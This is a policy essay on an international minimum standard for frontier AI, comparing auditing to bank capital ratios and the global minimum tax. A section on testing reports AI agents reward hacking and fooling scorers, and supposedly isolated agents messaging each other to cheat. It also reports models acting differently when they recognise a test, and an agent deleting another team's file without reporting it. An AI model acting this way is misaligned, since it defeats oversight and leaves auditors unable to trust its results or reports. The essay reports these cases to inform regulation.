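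Oversight also costs governments money. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the EU chapter's drafters recommending 100 staff for the EU's AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. The drafters also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because companies and the UK's AI Security Institute compete for the same experts. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its oversight office, and other host states could do the same.

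Whistleblower protection places little burden on honest companies, and it supports the other requirements by helping regulators find violations that companies keep out of their documents. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections apply only to staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general employment law. The EU code mentions refraining from retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Its drafters considered existing European protections inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel.

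The ability to shut a model down is the hardest item to define. California legislators included a shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but left it out of SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts the two bills and notes that SB 1047 also required extensive testing and incident reports within 72 hours. The EU code provides for withdrawing or recalling a model, which takes it off the market but does not necessarily stop the developer from running its own copies.

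A shutdown requirement addresses the risk that people lose control of a model whose actions affect other countries. A developer can stop the copies it runs in its own data centres or under contract with a cloud company, though a sudden interruption would harm customers who depend on the model. It cannot stop copies that others have downloaded, so a floor can require a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controls. Regular drills would cost little and would show whether engineers could carry out a shutdown.

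### A treaty with the power to pause development

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international AI agreements made since 2023 and recommended a stronger one, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Its rules would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The proposals they reviewed put this threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, generally below the levels in existing laws. Under the treaty, government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

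A safety institute or another public body would test any model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure the developer paused. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power each used, so that nobody could train a large model unnoticed. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Its designers consider American and Chinese participation essential.

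Under the EU code and SB 53, a company largely decides for itself whether its model is safe enough, and it may judge leniently if it fears losing a race. The treaty would give that decision to a public body, which could act before a dangerous model was finished. Governments have begun to consider such powers at home. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the American government stop a release.

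An international duty to pause is harder to agree on because the evidence may be disputed. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. They suggest that institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. AI regulators have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic.

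National loyalty could also bias the testing. Often only the host state's institute would have the security clearance for the most sensitive tests, so other states would have to accept its results. A government that wanted its leading company to win could press the institute to find the risk acceptable. The proposal for an International AI Organization, which would have states license large training runs, also depends on honest national regulators. An initial floor could require outside testing and require developers to hold back dangerous models. An internationally binding pause could wait until states trusted one another's tests.

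### Catastrophic risks alone, or rights and bias as well

A narrow floor would cover only catastrophic risks. GCSP argues that the major powers increasingly agree on four: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The EU code names almost the same four. SB 53 leaves out manipulation. It covers weapons, escape from control, and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. These count as catastrophic risks only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

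The European and Californian rules therefore overlap on three risks, not four. Manipulation would also be hard to include, because governments disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, and some would use such a rule against political speech they disliked.

A broad floor would also cover issues such as discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue for a wide framework centred on the United Nations. They report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Problems of reliability and digital security, human rights and privacy, and transparency and accountability made up over 60 per cent of the incidents. Growing press attention may explain part of the increase, but these harms are already happening, whereas the case for a narrow floor rests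 largely on disasters that have not occurred.

A broader floor could also attract more participants. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh emphasise that countries differ in how developed they are and in what they want from AI governance. A country with no frontier developers may care less about stolen model weights than about whether foreign models treat its citizens fairly, or whether it can use those models at all. Its participation would help the floor reach critical mass.

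Still, governments can already regulate most bias and privacy harms themselves, because these harms occur in the country where the system is used. Each additional duty would also give a reluctant government another reason not to join.

A framework convention could serve both aims. States would first sign a general treaty, then negotiate specific duties in separate protocols, as they did for climate change. The narrow floor could be the first protocol, and protocols on rights and access could follow. This would work only if the states that cared about catastrophic risk could adopt their protocol without waiting for the rest.

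Which states take part also affects how precise the requirements can be. Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers safety thresholds best suited to like-minded countries, because a threshold reflects how much risk a country will accept. For a group that includes both the United States and China, she recommends process standards such as incident response plans.

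### A draft floor

The draft below is narrow and mostly prescribes procedures. It sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because the American, South Korean and Chinese thresholds are already near that figure. The EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ pose systemic risk, but the drafters of its code expected it to cover only 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the lower threshold. The draft omits California's revenue test because a well-funded laboratory with no product yet could train a dangerous model. The draft's main weakness is that developers still propose their own risk limits, so a lenient regulator could approve loose ones. The wording would also need to be more exact for an auditor to check every item.

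1. **Scope.** Each participating state applies these rules to every developer in its territory that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The states review the figure every year.

2. **Risks.** The rules cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a model.

3. **Safety framework.** The developer publishes and follows a framework that sets a limit for each risk and states which protections each test result triggers. The regulator must approve the limits and any change that weakens them.

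4. **Tests.** The developer tests each new model for the three risks before release and before extensive internal use. It does not proceed while a risk exceeds the approved limit.

5. **Weights.** The developer protects unreleased weights against insiders and well-equipped criminal groups, and against foreign intelligence services once a model's capabilities make it a likely target.

6. **Incidents.** Within 72 hours of discovery, the developer reports any theft of weights, serious cyberattack by its model, failure of weapons safeguards, loss of control, or deception by a model that defeats monitoring. This applies even if nobody has come to harm. The regulator promptly sends a summary to the other participating states.

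7. **Outside assessment.** Before the release or extensive internal use of a substantially more capable model, an independent assessor checks the tests and the security of the weights. The assessor reports to the regulator as well as the developer.

8. **Whistleblowers.** Any employee or contractor may report a danger or violation to the regulator, and the developer may not retaliate.

9. **Shutdown.** The developer can promptly stop every copy of a model under its control, and demonstrates this to the regulator once a year.

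10. **Stricter rules.** Any participating state may require more.

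## Wording the floor so that an auditor can check it

An auditor can check a requirement if two competent people with the same records would reach the same verdict. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours comes close to meeting this test, because an auditor can use logs to find when engineers discovered the incident and an email to find when they reported it. A duty to keep security "adequate" fails the test because competent people can disagree about what is adequate. Precise wording matters more in an international floor than in a national law, because a government that wants to favour its own company can interpret a vague word generously without openly breaking the agreement.

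Bank regulators have gone further than most in expressing safety as a number that outsiders can recompute. Their main standard also shows the risk of letting companies supply part of that number themselves.

### The bank capital ratio

A bank's capital is its own money, mainly what shareholders have invested and the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The capital ratio is capital divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe loan of the same size.

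Suppose a bank has lent 100 million in mortgages and 100 million to companies. The regulator's table gives mortgages a risk weight of 35 per cent and company loans 100 per cent, so the risk-weighted assets are 35 + 100 = 135 million. With a minimum ratio of 8 per cent, the bank needs 10.8 million of capital. An auditor can check this with only the loan records and the regulator's table.

Such broad categories give a loan to a thriving manufacturer the same risk weight as a loan to a failing one. The second version of the Basel standards, which Germany introduced in 2007, therefore let banks calculate risk weights with their own supervisor-approved models. If the example bank's risk-weighted assets came to 60 million under its model, its requirement would fall to 4.8 million, even though its loans had not changed. A later reform added an output floor, which keeps the modelled total at or above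 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard weights.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's weights | 135 million | 10.8 million |
| Bank's own model | 60 million | 4.8 million |
| Own model with output floor | 97.9 million | 7.8 million |

### What banks did with their own models

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) studies how German banks used this freedom. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only 45 applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. These banks switched one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, a bank's estimates of default risk determined its capital requirement for some loans and did not affect it for others.

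| | Bank's estimate affects its requirement | Estimate makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, 2008–2012 | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

Banks might have switched different kinds of loans first, so the researchers also compared loans from different banks to the same company in the same year. The banks' estimates of the chance that the company would default were systematically lower where a lower estimate reduced the bank's capital requirement. The interest rates suggest that this was not an honest mistake, because banks charged more for the loans that their models rated as safer. Banks also understated risk most where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. In the final version of the article, Behn, Haselmann and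 Vig (2022) report that banks with more to gain understated risk more.

German supervisors inspected banks on site, required them to compare their estimates with actual defaults every year, and approved a model only after a bank had used it internally for three years. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so a supervisor could hardly check every choice.

The output floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating risk. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules in general, but Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, argues that ratios which ignore risk altogether are counterproductive, because the problem is that banks hide which model they believe. He would instead penalise banks that report low risk and then suffer abnormal losses, though he says this penalty needs adjusting for rare, extreme risks. This is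 a serious difficulty for AI, since a developer with a recklessly low estimate of a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe would usually have a clean record.

### Counting computation

The closest AI equivalent to the loan records is a log of the computation used in training. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and busy 40 per cent of the time. The total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can check this against a second estimate, because training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the two figures were far apart, the auditor would look for missing records.

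The computation used to train a model, however, is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to decide which models need a closer look. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, lists among its main challenges that a computation threshold may be inadequate. For example, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the computation.

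Even as a filter, the threshold needs counting rules. The run in the example stays below the draft floor's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but another 45 days would put it above. A developer could stop at day 100, call the next 45 days a separate project and claim that neither run was covered. The rule should count all the computation that contributed to the final weights, regardless of who performed it or where.

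### Capabilities and risks

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as giving a beginner working instructions for a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than computation and think it should be the main trigger for additional protections. It is still a proxy, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

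A more precise threshold is easier for an auditor to check, but it may be a poorer measure of danger. Two experts are more likely to agree on whether a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, on a test that a government institute keeps secret, than on whether it gives a beginner "meaningful help". But a developer can train its model to do badly on a particular test, and a high score does not necessarily mean practical skill.

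Risk thresholds avoid the proxy by stating how likely a given harm may be. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits would let governments compare cyber and biological risks on the same scale, and that a company that had committed to a number could not decide afterwards that whatever risk it had found was acceptable.

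For AI, though, the risk estimate depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Suppose one analyst assumes that ten people a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a new model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The model then adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of an attack. Another analyst assumes one such person and a rise from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, which adds only 0.01 percentage points. The estimates differ by a factor of 100, and an auditor has no records to help choose between them. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The German banks did this even though they had far better data.

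They therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. *AI risk thresholds*, which the European think tank CFG wrote before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, proposes that governments start with interim thresholds that combine computing power with abilities such as self-replication. Experts would turn these into numerical benchmarks where they could. CFG notes that food safety and radiology regulators have also relied on expert consensus where data were scarce. If a floor uses interim thresholds, they have to be exact enough to audit from the start, even if the states expect to revise them.

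### How many tests are enough

Suppose the floor required a developer to show that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The auditor needs about 300 tests without a failure to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000. If one test fails, the second number rises to about 47,000. Showing that a model meets aviation's rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

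An auditor can afford to run thirty thousand automated conversations, but not thirty thousand laboratory trials of whether beginners can follow a model's instructions. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a service with ten million conversations a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) often aren't independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. In the worst case, an auditor who ran 30,000 agents in 300 teams might have only 300 independent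 results, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

Agents may communicate even when testers try to prevent it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

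Someone also has to notice each failure. If a monitor misses half of them, an auditor needs twice as many clean tests, or 60,000 instead of 30,000. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise presents its figures on cheating as what its tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model. Asking the models about their cheating can't replace monitoring. When the British institute did so after its tests, five leading models called the cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

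A more reliable approach is to design tests that make cheating detectable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. An auditor could repeat such a test and get a comparable result without relying on anyone's judgement. The test would still miss cheating through loopholes that the designers had not planted.

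Random test questions also differ from real use because some users search for whatever makes a model fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an American security startup's public record of safety tests, includes contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. At 0.3 per cent, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A floor should therefore specify how much effort testers must put into attacking the model, as well as how many questions they must ask.

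The most troublesome assumption is that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models increasingly tell the two apart. If a model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, an auditor would need 300,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. If it recognised every test, no number would be enough. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, with personal details removed, and by keeping them secret. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. None of these methods lets them calculate how often they were fooled.

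### Ranking models without defining safe

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, publicly compares frontier models. Its cheating benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

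| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These differences are too large to be chance, and they matter to a buyer choosing between the top and bottom of the table. But the tracker does not establish what rate would be safe, which depends on how the agent is used. An agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs could still do great harm if it worked unsupervised on a power grid, while one that cheats in half of them may be harmless in a video game.

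If negotiators nevertheless wrote a limit of 5 per cent into the floor, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass on its average of 4.1 per cent but fail on the upper end of its confidence interval, which Faisal reports as 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The result would therefore depend on which figure the rule used. With 25 scenarios and five runs of each, even a model that never cheated in the test could have a true cheating rate of up to 2.4 per cent, and more if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result.

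A government could also favour its own company by arguing for one benchmark over another. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest on the tracker's test of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent, but they did worse than others on cheating. The tester may have interests too. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

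### Process duties and compute permits

Process duties specify what a developer must do rather than how safe its model must be. An auditor can determine today whether a company published its framework, ran the tests it promised, gave an outside assessor access and reported a theft on time. The evidence is contracts, logs and messages that companies already keep or could easily start keeping.

The German banks followed an elaborate process of approval and annual checks and still understated their risks. A developer could similarly document a weak set of tests perfectly. *Certified Safe* proposes a more substantive process, modelled on how American regulators certify aircraft types. While a model is in training, the regulator lists specific requirements for it, and the developer proposes an experiment to demonstrate each one. After training, the regulator verifies the experiments. This order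 prevents the developer from choosing whichever test its finished model happens to pass. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that designing reliable experiments remains a major challenge.

Under the same proposal, developers would also estimate before training how a model's capabilities will progress. These forecasts could partly replace the record of defaults that bank supervisors have and AI regulators lack. A regulator could compare each forecast with the finished model and, following Colliard's idea, impose stricter testing on developers that repeatedly underestimate capabilities. The regulator would learn about developers' honesty and competence without waiting for a disaster.

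*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a rule closer to the capital ratio. A regulator would cap the total computation available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits for their share. Each developer would have a risk multiplier set by independent evaluations. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need permits for 4 × 10²⁵ with a multiplier of 0.8, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ with a multiplier of 1.5. Better safeguards would therefore save developers money, and random audits with escalating penalties would discourage cheating.

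The scheme is attractive because cloud companies already measure and bill for computation. Christoph compares it with carbon trading in the EU, where covered emissions have fallen by about 47 per cent since 2005. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and he concedes that computation is not itself harm. The permit price would therefore depend on the multiplier, which would depend on the same uncertain evaluations as any other safety rule. Developers would have a direct financial reason to influence those evaluations, just as banks had a reason to influence their risk weights. A minimum multiplier, similar to the output floor, would limit what they could gain by doing so.

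Christoph replies that imperfect pricing is still better than none. That may be right within one country, but an international system would first require governments to agree on a worldwide cap and on who received the permits. A government that regards AI as decisive for its security would be unlikely to accept either. Process duties don't require such an agreement, and states can begin auditing them now. They also require the same records of computation that a permit system would need later.

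### The draft floor, item by item

Most of the draft floor consists of process duties, so an auditor could check much of it already. The weak points are words such as "limit", "promptly" and "substantially".

| Item | What an auditor can check now | What the wording still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Chip logs, model size and amount of training data | A rule that adds up all computation behind the final weights, including split runs and training on another model's answers |
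| 2. Risks | Nothing by itself | A list of forbidden outcomes for each risk, which testers can turn into tasks |
| 3. Safety framework | Publication, and whether the developer followed it | A common test that restricts how lenient the approved limits can be |
| 4. Tests | Whether the tests took place, and when | The number of tests, the failures allowed and the effort spent on attacks, all fixed in advance |
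| 5. Weights | Access lists, encryption and the register of copies | A simulated break-in by outsiders with a stated budget and time |
| 6. Incidents | The time between discovery and report | A definition of discovery, such as the first written record of a suspected incident |
| 7. Outside assessment | The assessor's contract, access and report | A number in place of "substantially more capable", and a limit on the assessor's income from the developer |
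| 8. Whistleblowers | Whether a reporting channel exists and staff know about it | Little, since courts have to judge retaliation case by case |
| 9. Shutdown | A timed drill, checked against the register of copies | A number of minutes in place of "promptly" |
| 10. Stricter rules | The text of national law | Nothing |

For the tests in item 4, the floor could require 3,000 independent attempts to obtain forbidden help, with no success. That result would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 under the test conditions, and the wording of the floor should go no further. The developer would also have to report every round of testing, because an auditor who saw only a successful round could not tell whether the model had failed others. A model that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases has a 5 per cent chance of passing one round by luck, but a better than even chance of passing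 at least one round in 14.

The limits in item 3 could work like the output floor. Participating states would agree on a common set of secret tests that places each model in one of, say, four danger levels, with minimum protections for each. A developer could present its own evidence that the tests overstate the danger, but this could lower the model by one level at most. This would limit how much a lenient regulator could favour its national company. The states would have to replace the tests often, because questions leak and models improve, and each state would have to trust whoever kept the tests not to pass them to a developer in the keeper's own country.

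## Giving states a reason to adopt the floor: the global minimum tax

Even a precisely worded floor binds a developer only where a government has written it into law, and a government that attracts companies with lax rules has the least reason to do that. The negotiators of the global minimum tax had the same problem with low-tax states. They let other states collect the minimum whenever a low-tax state declined to. The company pays the same amount either way, and the state that refused gets none of the extra money.

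### Who collects the missing tax

The tax applies to multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two or more of the last four years. According to the OECD's *FAQs on Model GloBE Rules*, this threshold still covers over 90 per cent of the world's corporate tax base.

Suppose such a group has a subsidiary in a low-tax state. The subsidiary earns €100 million and pays €5 million in tax, so its effective rate is 5 per cent, ten points below the minimum. The rules exclude some of the profit, based on the subsidiary's payroll and its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, so that states can still offer low taxes to companies that do real work there. If the exclusion is €20 million, the group owes 10 per cent of the remaining €80 million, or €8 million. Three kinds of state can collect it, in a fixed order.

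1. **The host state**, where the subsidiary is located, has the first claim. If it has a domestic top-up tax, it collects the €8 million and nothing is left for anyone else.

2. **The parent's state** comes next. If the host has no top-up tax, the parent-state rule lets the country where the group has its headquarters collect the €8 million from the parent company.

3. **Other states where the group operates** can collect if neither of those two does. Those that apply the residual rule divide the €8 million among themselves, half of it in proportion to the group's employees and half in proportion to its tangible assets.

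Suppose two states apply the residual rule to a group that owes €8 million. The first has 75 per cent of the group's employees in the two states and 45 per cent of its tangible assets there. Its share is the average of those figures, 60 per cent, so it collects €4.8 million and the second collects €3.2 million. If the second state repealed its rule, the first could claim the whole €8 million, so the repeal would not reduce what the group owed.

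The host's choice therefore depends on what other states would do. The table gives the results in millions of euros, assuming the subsidiary stays.

| Host state's policy | Host's revenue | Group's total tax if another state would collect | Group's total tax if no other state would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rate, no top-up | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| 5% rate with domestic top-up | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 15% rate | 15 | 15 | 15 |

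If another state would collect the top-up tax, a host without its own gives up €8 million and saves the company nothing. If no other state would collect it, the host is still offering a real discount, and a top-up tax might drive the company away. Raising the ordinary rate to 15 per cent would bring in the most from this subsidiary, but it would also apply to profit from real activity and to smaller companies that are exempt from the minimum tax.

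### How complete the backstop has to be

A host can gain from a top-up tax even if other states would collect from only some of its companies. Suppose the state in the example hosts 100 identical subsidiaries, which together pay it €500 million. It adds a top-up tax, and every group that no other state would have taxed leaves at once. The remaining groups pay €13 million each, so the host collects more than before if at least 39 stay.

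The number of companies the host must keep depends on its starting tax rate. At 12.5 per cent, the top-up would raise each subsidiary's bill from €12.5 million to only €14.5 million. In the same worst case, the host would need to keep 87 of the 100 companies, but few would probably leave over such a small increase. A state that had charged no tax would collect revenue from any company that stayed, though it might still lose some of the fees and jobs it had gained by hosting companies.

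A fairly small group of adopters can reach most of the companies. In January 2024 the OECD estimated that the tax would cover about 90 per cent of groups above the threshold by 2025, although only 45 jurisdictions had implemented it or announced plans to. Fair Tax Mark's *Latest analysis of impact of 15% Global Minimum Tax on large multinationals* reports the estimate. A later deal, in January 2026, exempted American groups from the parent-state and residual rules.

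The other two kinds of state also need a reason to act. A parent company's home state may want its companies to keep paying low foreign taxes so they can compete with groups based elsewhere. But as Koch and colleagues explain, declining to collect the tax helps those companies only if no host or third state collects it instead. States that apply the residual rule can gain revenue, and they protect their own companies from lightly taxed foreign rivals. But they also risk losing staff and equipment, because a group can reduce its exposure by moving them to states that don't apply the rule.

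The residual rule is therefore the least attractive of the three to adopt, although the threat of it is supposed to push states to adopt the other two. If that threat worked perfectly, host and parent states would collect all the top-up tax and the residual rule would raise nothing. A government has little reason to take political risks at home to adopt such a rule unless it expects others to adopt it too.

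The UK showed this caution. According to the UK government's *Pillar 2 Summary of Responses* (2022), ministers planned to introduce the parent-state rule in April 2023 and the residual rule at least a year later, while watching what other countries did. The rules eventually took effect in 2024 and 2025 respectively.

### Which states adopted it

Koch and colleagues tracked the three layers in 218 tax systems, a count that includes territories such as Jersey as well as independent states.

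| Tax systems with each layer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 |
| Parent-state rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Residual rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

By 2026, 33 tax systems had all three layers, 30 had one or two, and 155 had none, including those of China, India and the United States. That is a poor result for a plan that more than 135 governments endorsed in 2021. Still, the gap is smaller than it looks from these counts, because most of the 155 have headline rates of at least 15 per cent, and companies there usually owe less top-up tax or none.

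Adoption by low-tax states matters more. Of 33 tax systems with headline rates below 15 per cent in 2021, 16 had a domestic top-up tax by 2026, as did 14 of the 22 places the researchers class as tax havens. Eleven of those 14 havens also had the parent-state rule, but only five had the residual rule, so most relied on other states to provide the final backstop.

Of the 33 tax systems with the residual rule, 26 are in Europe. An EU directive required member states to adopt both the parent-state rule and the residual rule, though those with few multinational headquarters could postpone them. This last backstop therefore exists largely because the EU could bind its members by law. The promise of revenue probably would not have been enough.

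The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, which have adopted none of the three layers, show when a state can still benefit from refusing the minimum tax. Between 2020 and 2024 they received about a fifth of Chinese direct investment abroad, and the Cayman Islands alone received about 6 per cent of American investment. Neither China nor the United States applies the parent-state rule, so a top-up tax in the islands would often raise the total tax on companies there.

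Bermuda is also listed among the tax systems that have adopted none of the minimum tax rules, but this is partly because of what its tax is called. In 2025 it introduced a 15 per cent corporate tax that applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold, and this tax is very similar to a domestic top-up tax.

Koch and colleagues also tested statistically whether states respond to one another. For each of 104 countries, they calculated what share of the ten countries that had invested most in it applied the parent-state rule. One more of those ten applying the rule was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point higher chance that the country had a domestic top-up tax. The order of the rules should produce this pattern, since a host has more reason to collect the tax when its investors' home states would otherwise collect it.

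The estimate is imprecise, however, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to about 15 points. It also doesn't account for EU membership. EU countries invest heavily in one another, and a directive required them to adopt the parent-state rule together, so some of the pattern may come from the directive rather than from governments reacting to one another.

The study found no similar effect for the residual rule. That rule may still have an effect, but every tax system that had it also had the parent-state rule, so the two are hard to separate in the data. The evidence for the parent-state rule is therefore stronger. For AI, this suggests that a low-standard host's behavior may depend most on the home countries of the companies it attracts.

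### Where the competition went

The long fall in headline tax rates appears to have stopped. The OECD average fell from 24.7 per cent in 2015 to 23.3 per cent in 2021, the year of the agreement, then rose to about 24.2 per cent by 2025. Few states in the middle cut their rates towards the new minimum. Of the 67 tax systems with rates between 15 and 25 per cent in 2021, three cut their rate in the next four years and 13 raised it. Governments also had pandemic debts to pay in those years, so the agreement may explain only part of the change.

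Most of the larger low-tax economies kept their low headline rates and added a domestic top-up tax. Ireland stayed at 12.5 per cent, Bulgaria and Qatar at 10 per cent and Hungary at 9 per cent. Smaller companies in these countries still pay the low rate, and large groups still benefit from it on the part of their profit that the rules exempt from the top-up on account of real activity.

Governments also turned to tax credits, which the rules penalize less than low rates. Suppose a state taxes the example's subsidiary at 15 per cent and wants to give €5 million back. If it cuts the tax bill to €10 million, the effective rate falls to 10 per cent, and the top-up tax is 5 per cent of €80 million, or €4 million. But if it pays the €5 million as a refundable credit that meets the rules' conditions, the payment counts as extra income instead of a tax cut. The effective rate is then 15 divided by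 105, or 14.3 per cent, and the top-up is only about €0.6 million. The company keeps about €4.4 million of the €5 million, instead of €1 million.

According to Koch and colleagues, states including Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore have introduced or redesigned credits to qualify for this treatment. Bermuda did too, with a 2025 law that gives large groups, especially insurers, credits linked to their local staff and spending. By contrast, governments barely changed the special low rates that many of them offer on patent income, even though the minimum tax has made those rates less valuable to large groups.

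This kind of competition favours rich countries. A poor country could once attract a factory with a tax holiday, which requires no cash and little administration. With a refundable credit, the government may have to pay the company. Vietnam, which relied on tax holidays and similar breaks, has been looking for other incentives because the old ones may no longer work.

Competition for real investment may be less harmful than competition for profits that exist only on paper, since a country at least gets workers and equipment for its money. But the credits also show how much the effect of a minimum standard can depend on a definition. An AI floor might have a similar weakness if it exempted models that resemble one already assessed. A host country that could no longer waive the tests might decide that almost every model its companies built was similar enough to be exempt.

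### How companies responded

The OECD (2026) studied the tax's first year, 2024, by comparing groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The two sets of companies are similar in size and face the same economic conditions, so if their tax rates diverge once the tax starts, the tax is the likely reason.

Effective tax rates rose for groups above the threshold relative to those below it. The economists found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment. They estimated that the tax had raised €79 billion to €109 billion, which Thomas, reporting for Reuters, put at 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue.

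The comparison works well for companies near the threshold, but it is less informative about the largest technology and drug companies, which have many times the revenue and more ways to move profits. One year is also a short time to detect changes in investment, because companies plan factories and laboratories well in advance. Since no state applied the residual rule in 2024, the study cannot show what happens when companies face all three layers.

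Michel (2026) argues against the tax for the Cato Institute in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*. He notes that the OECD's study found that effective rates rose by 1.7 percentage points. He calculates, using other research on how taxes affect investment, that this rise would eventually reduce investment by about 8 per cent. He also points out that the revenue was about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023.

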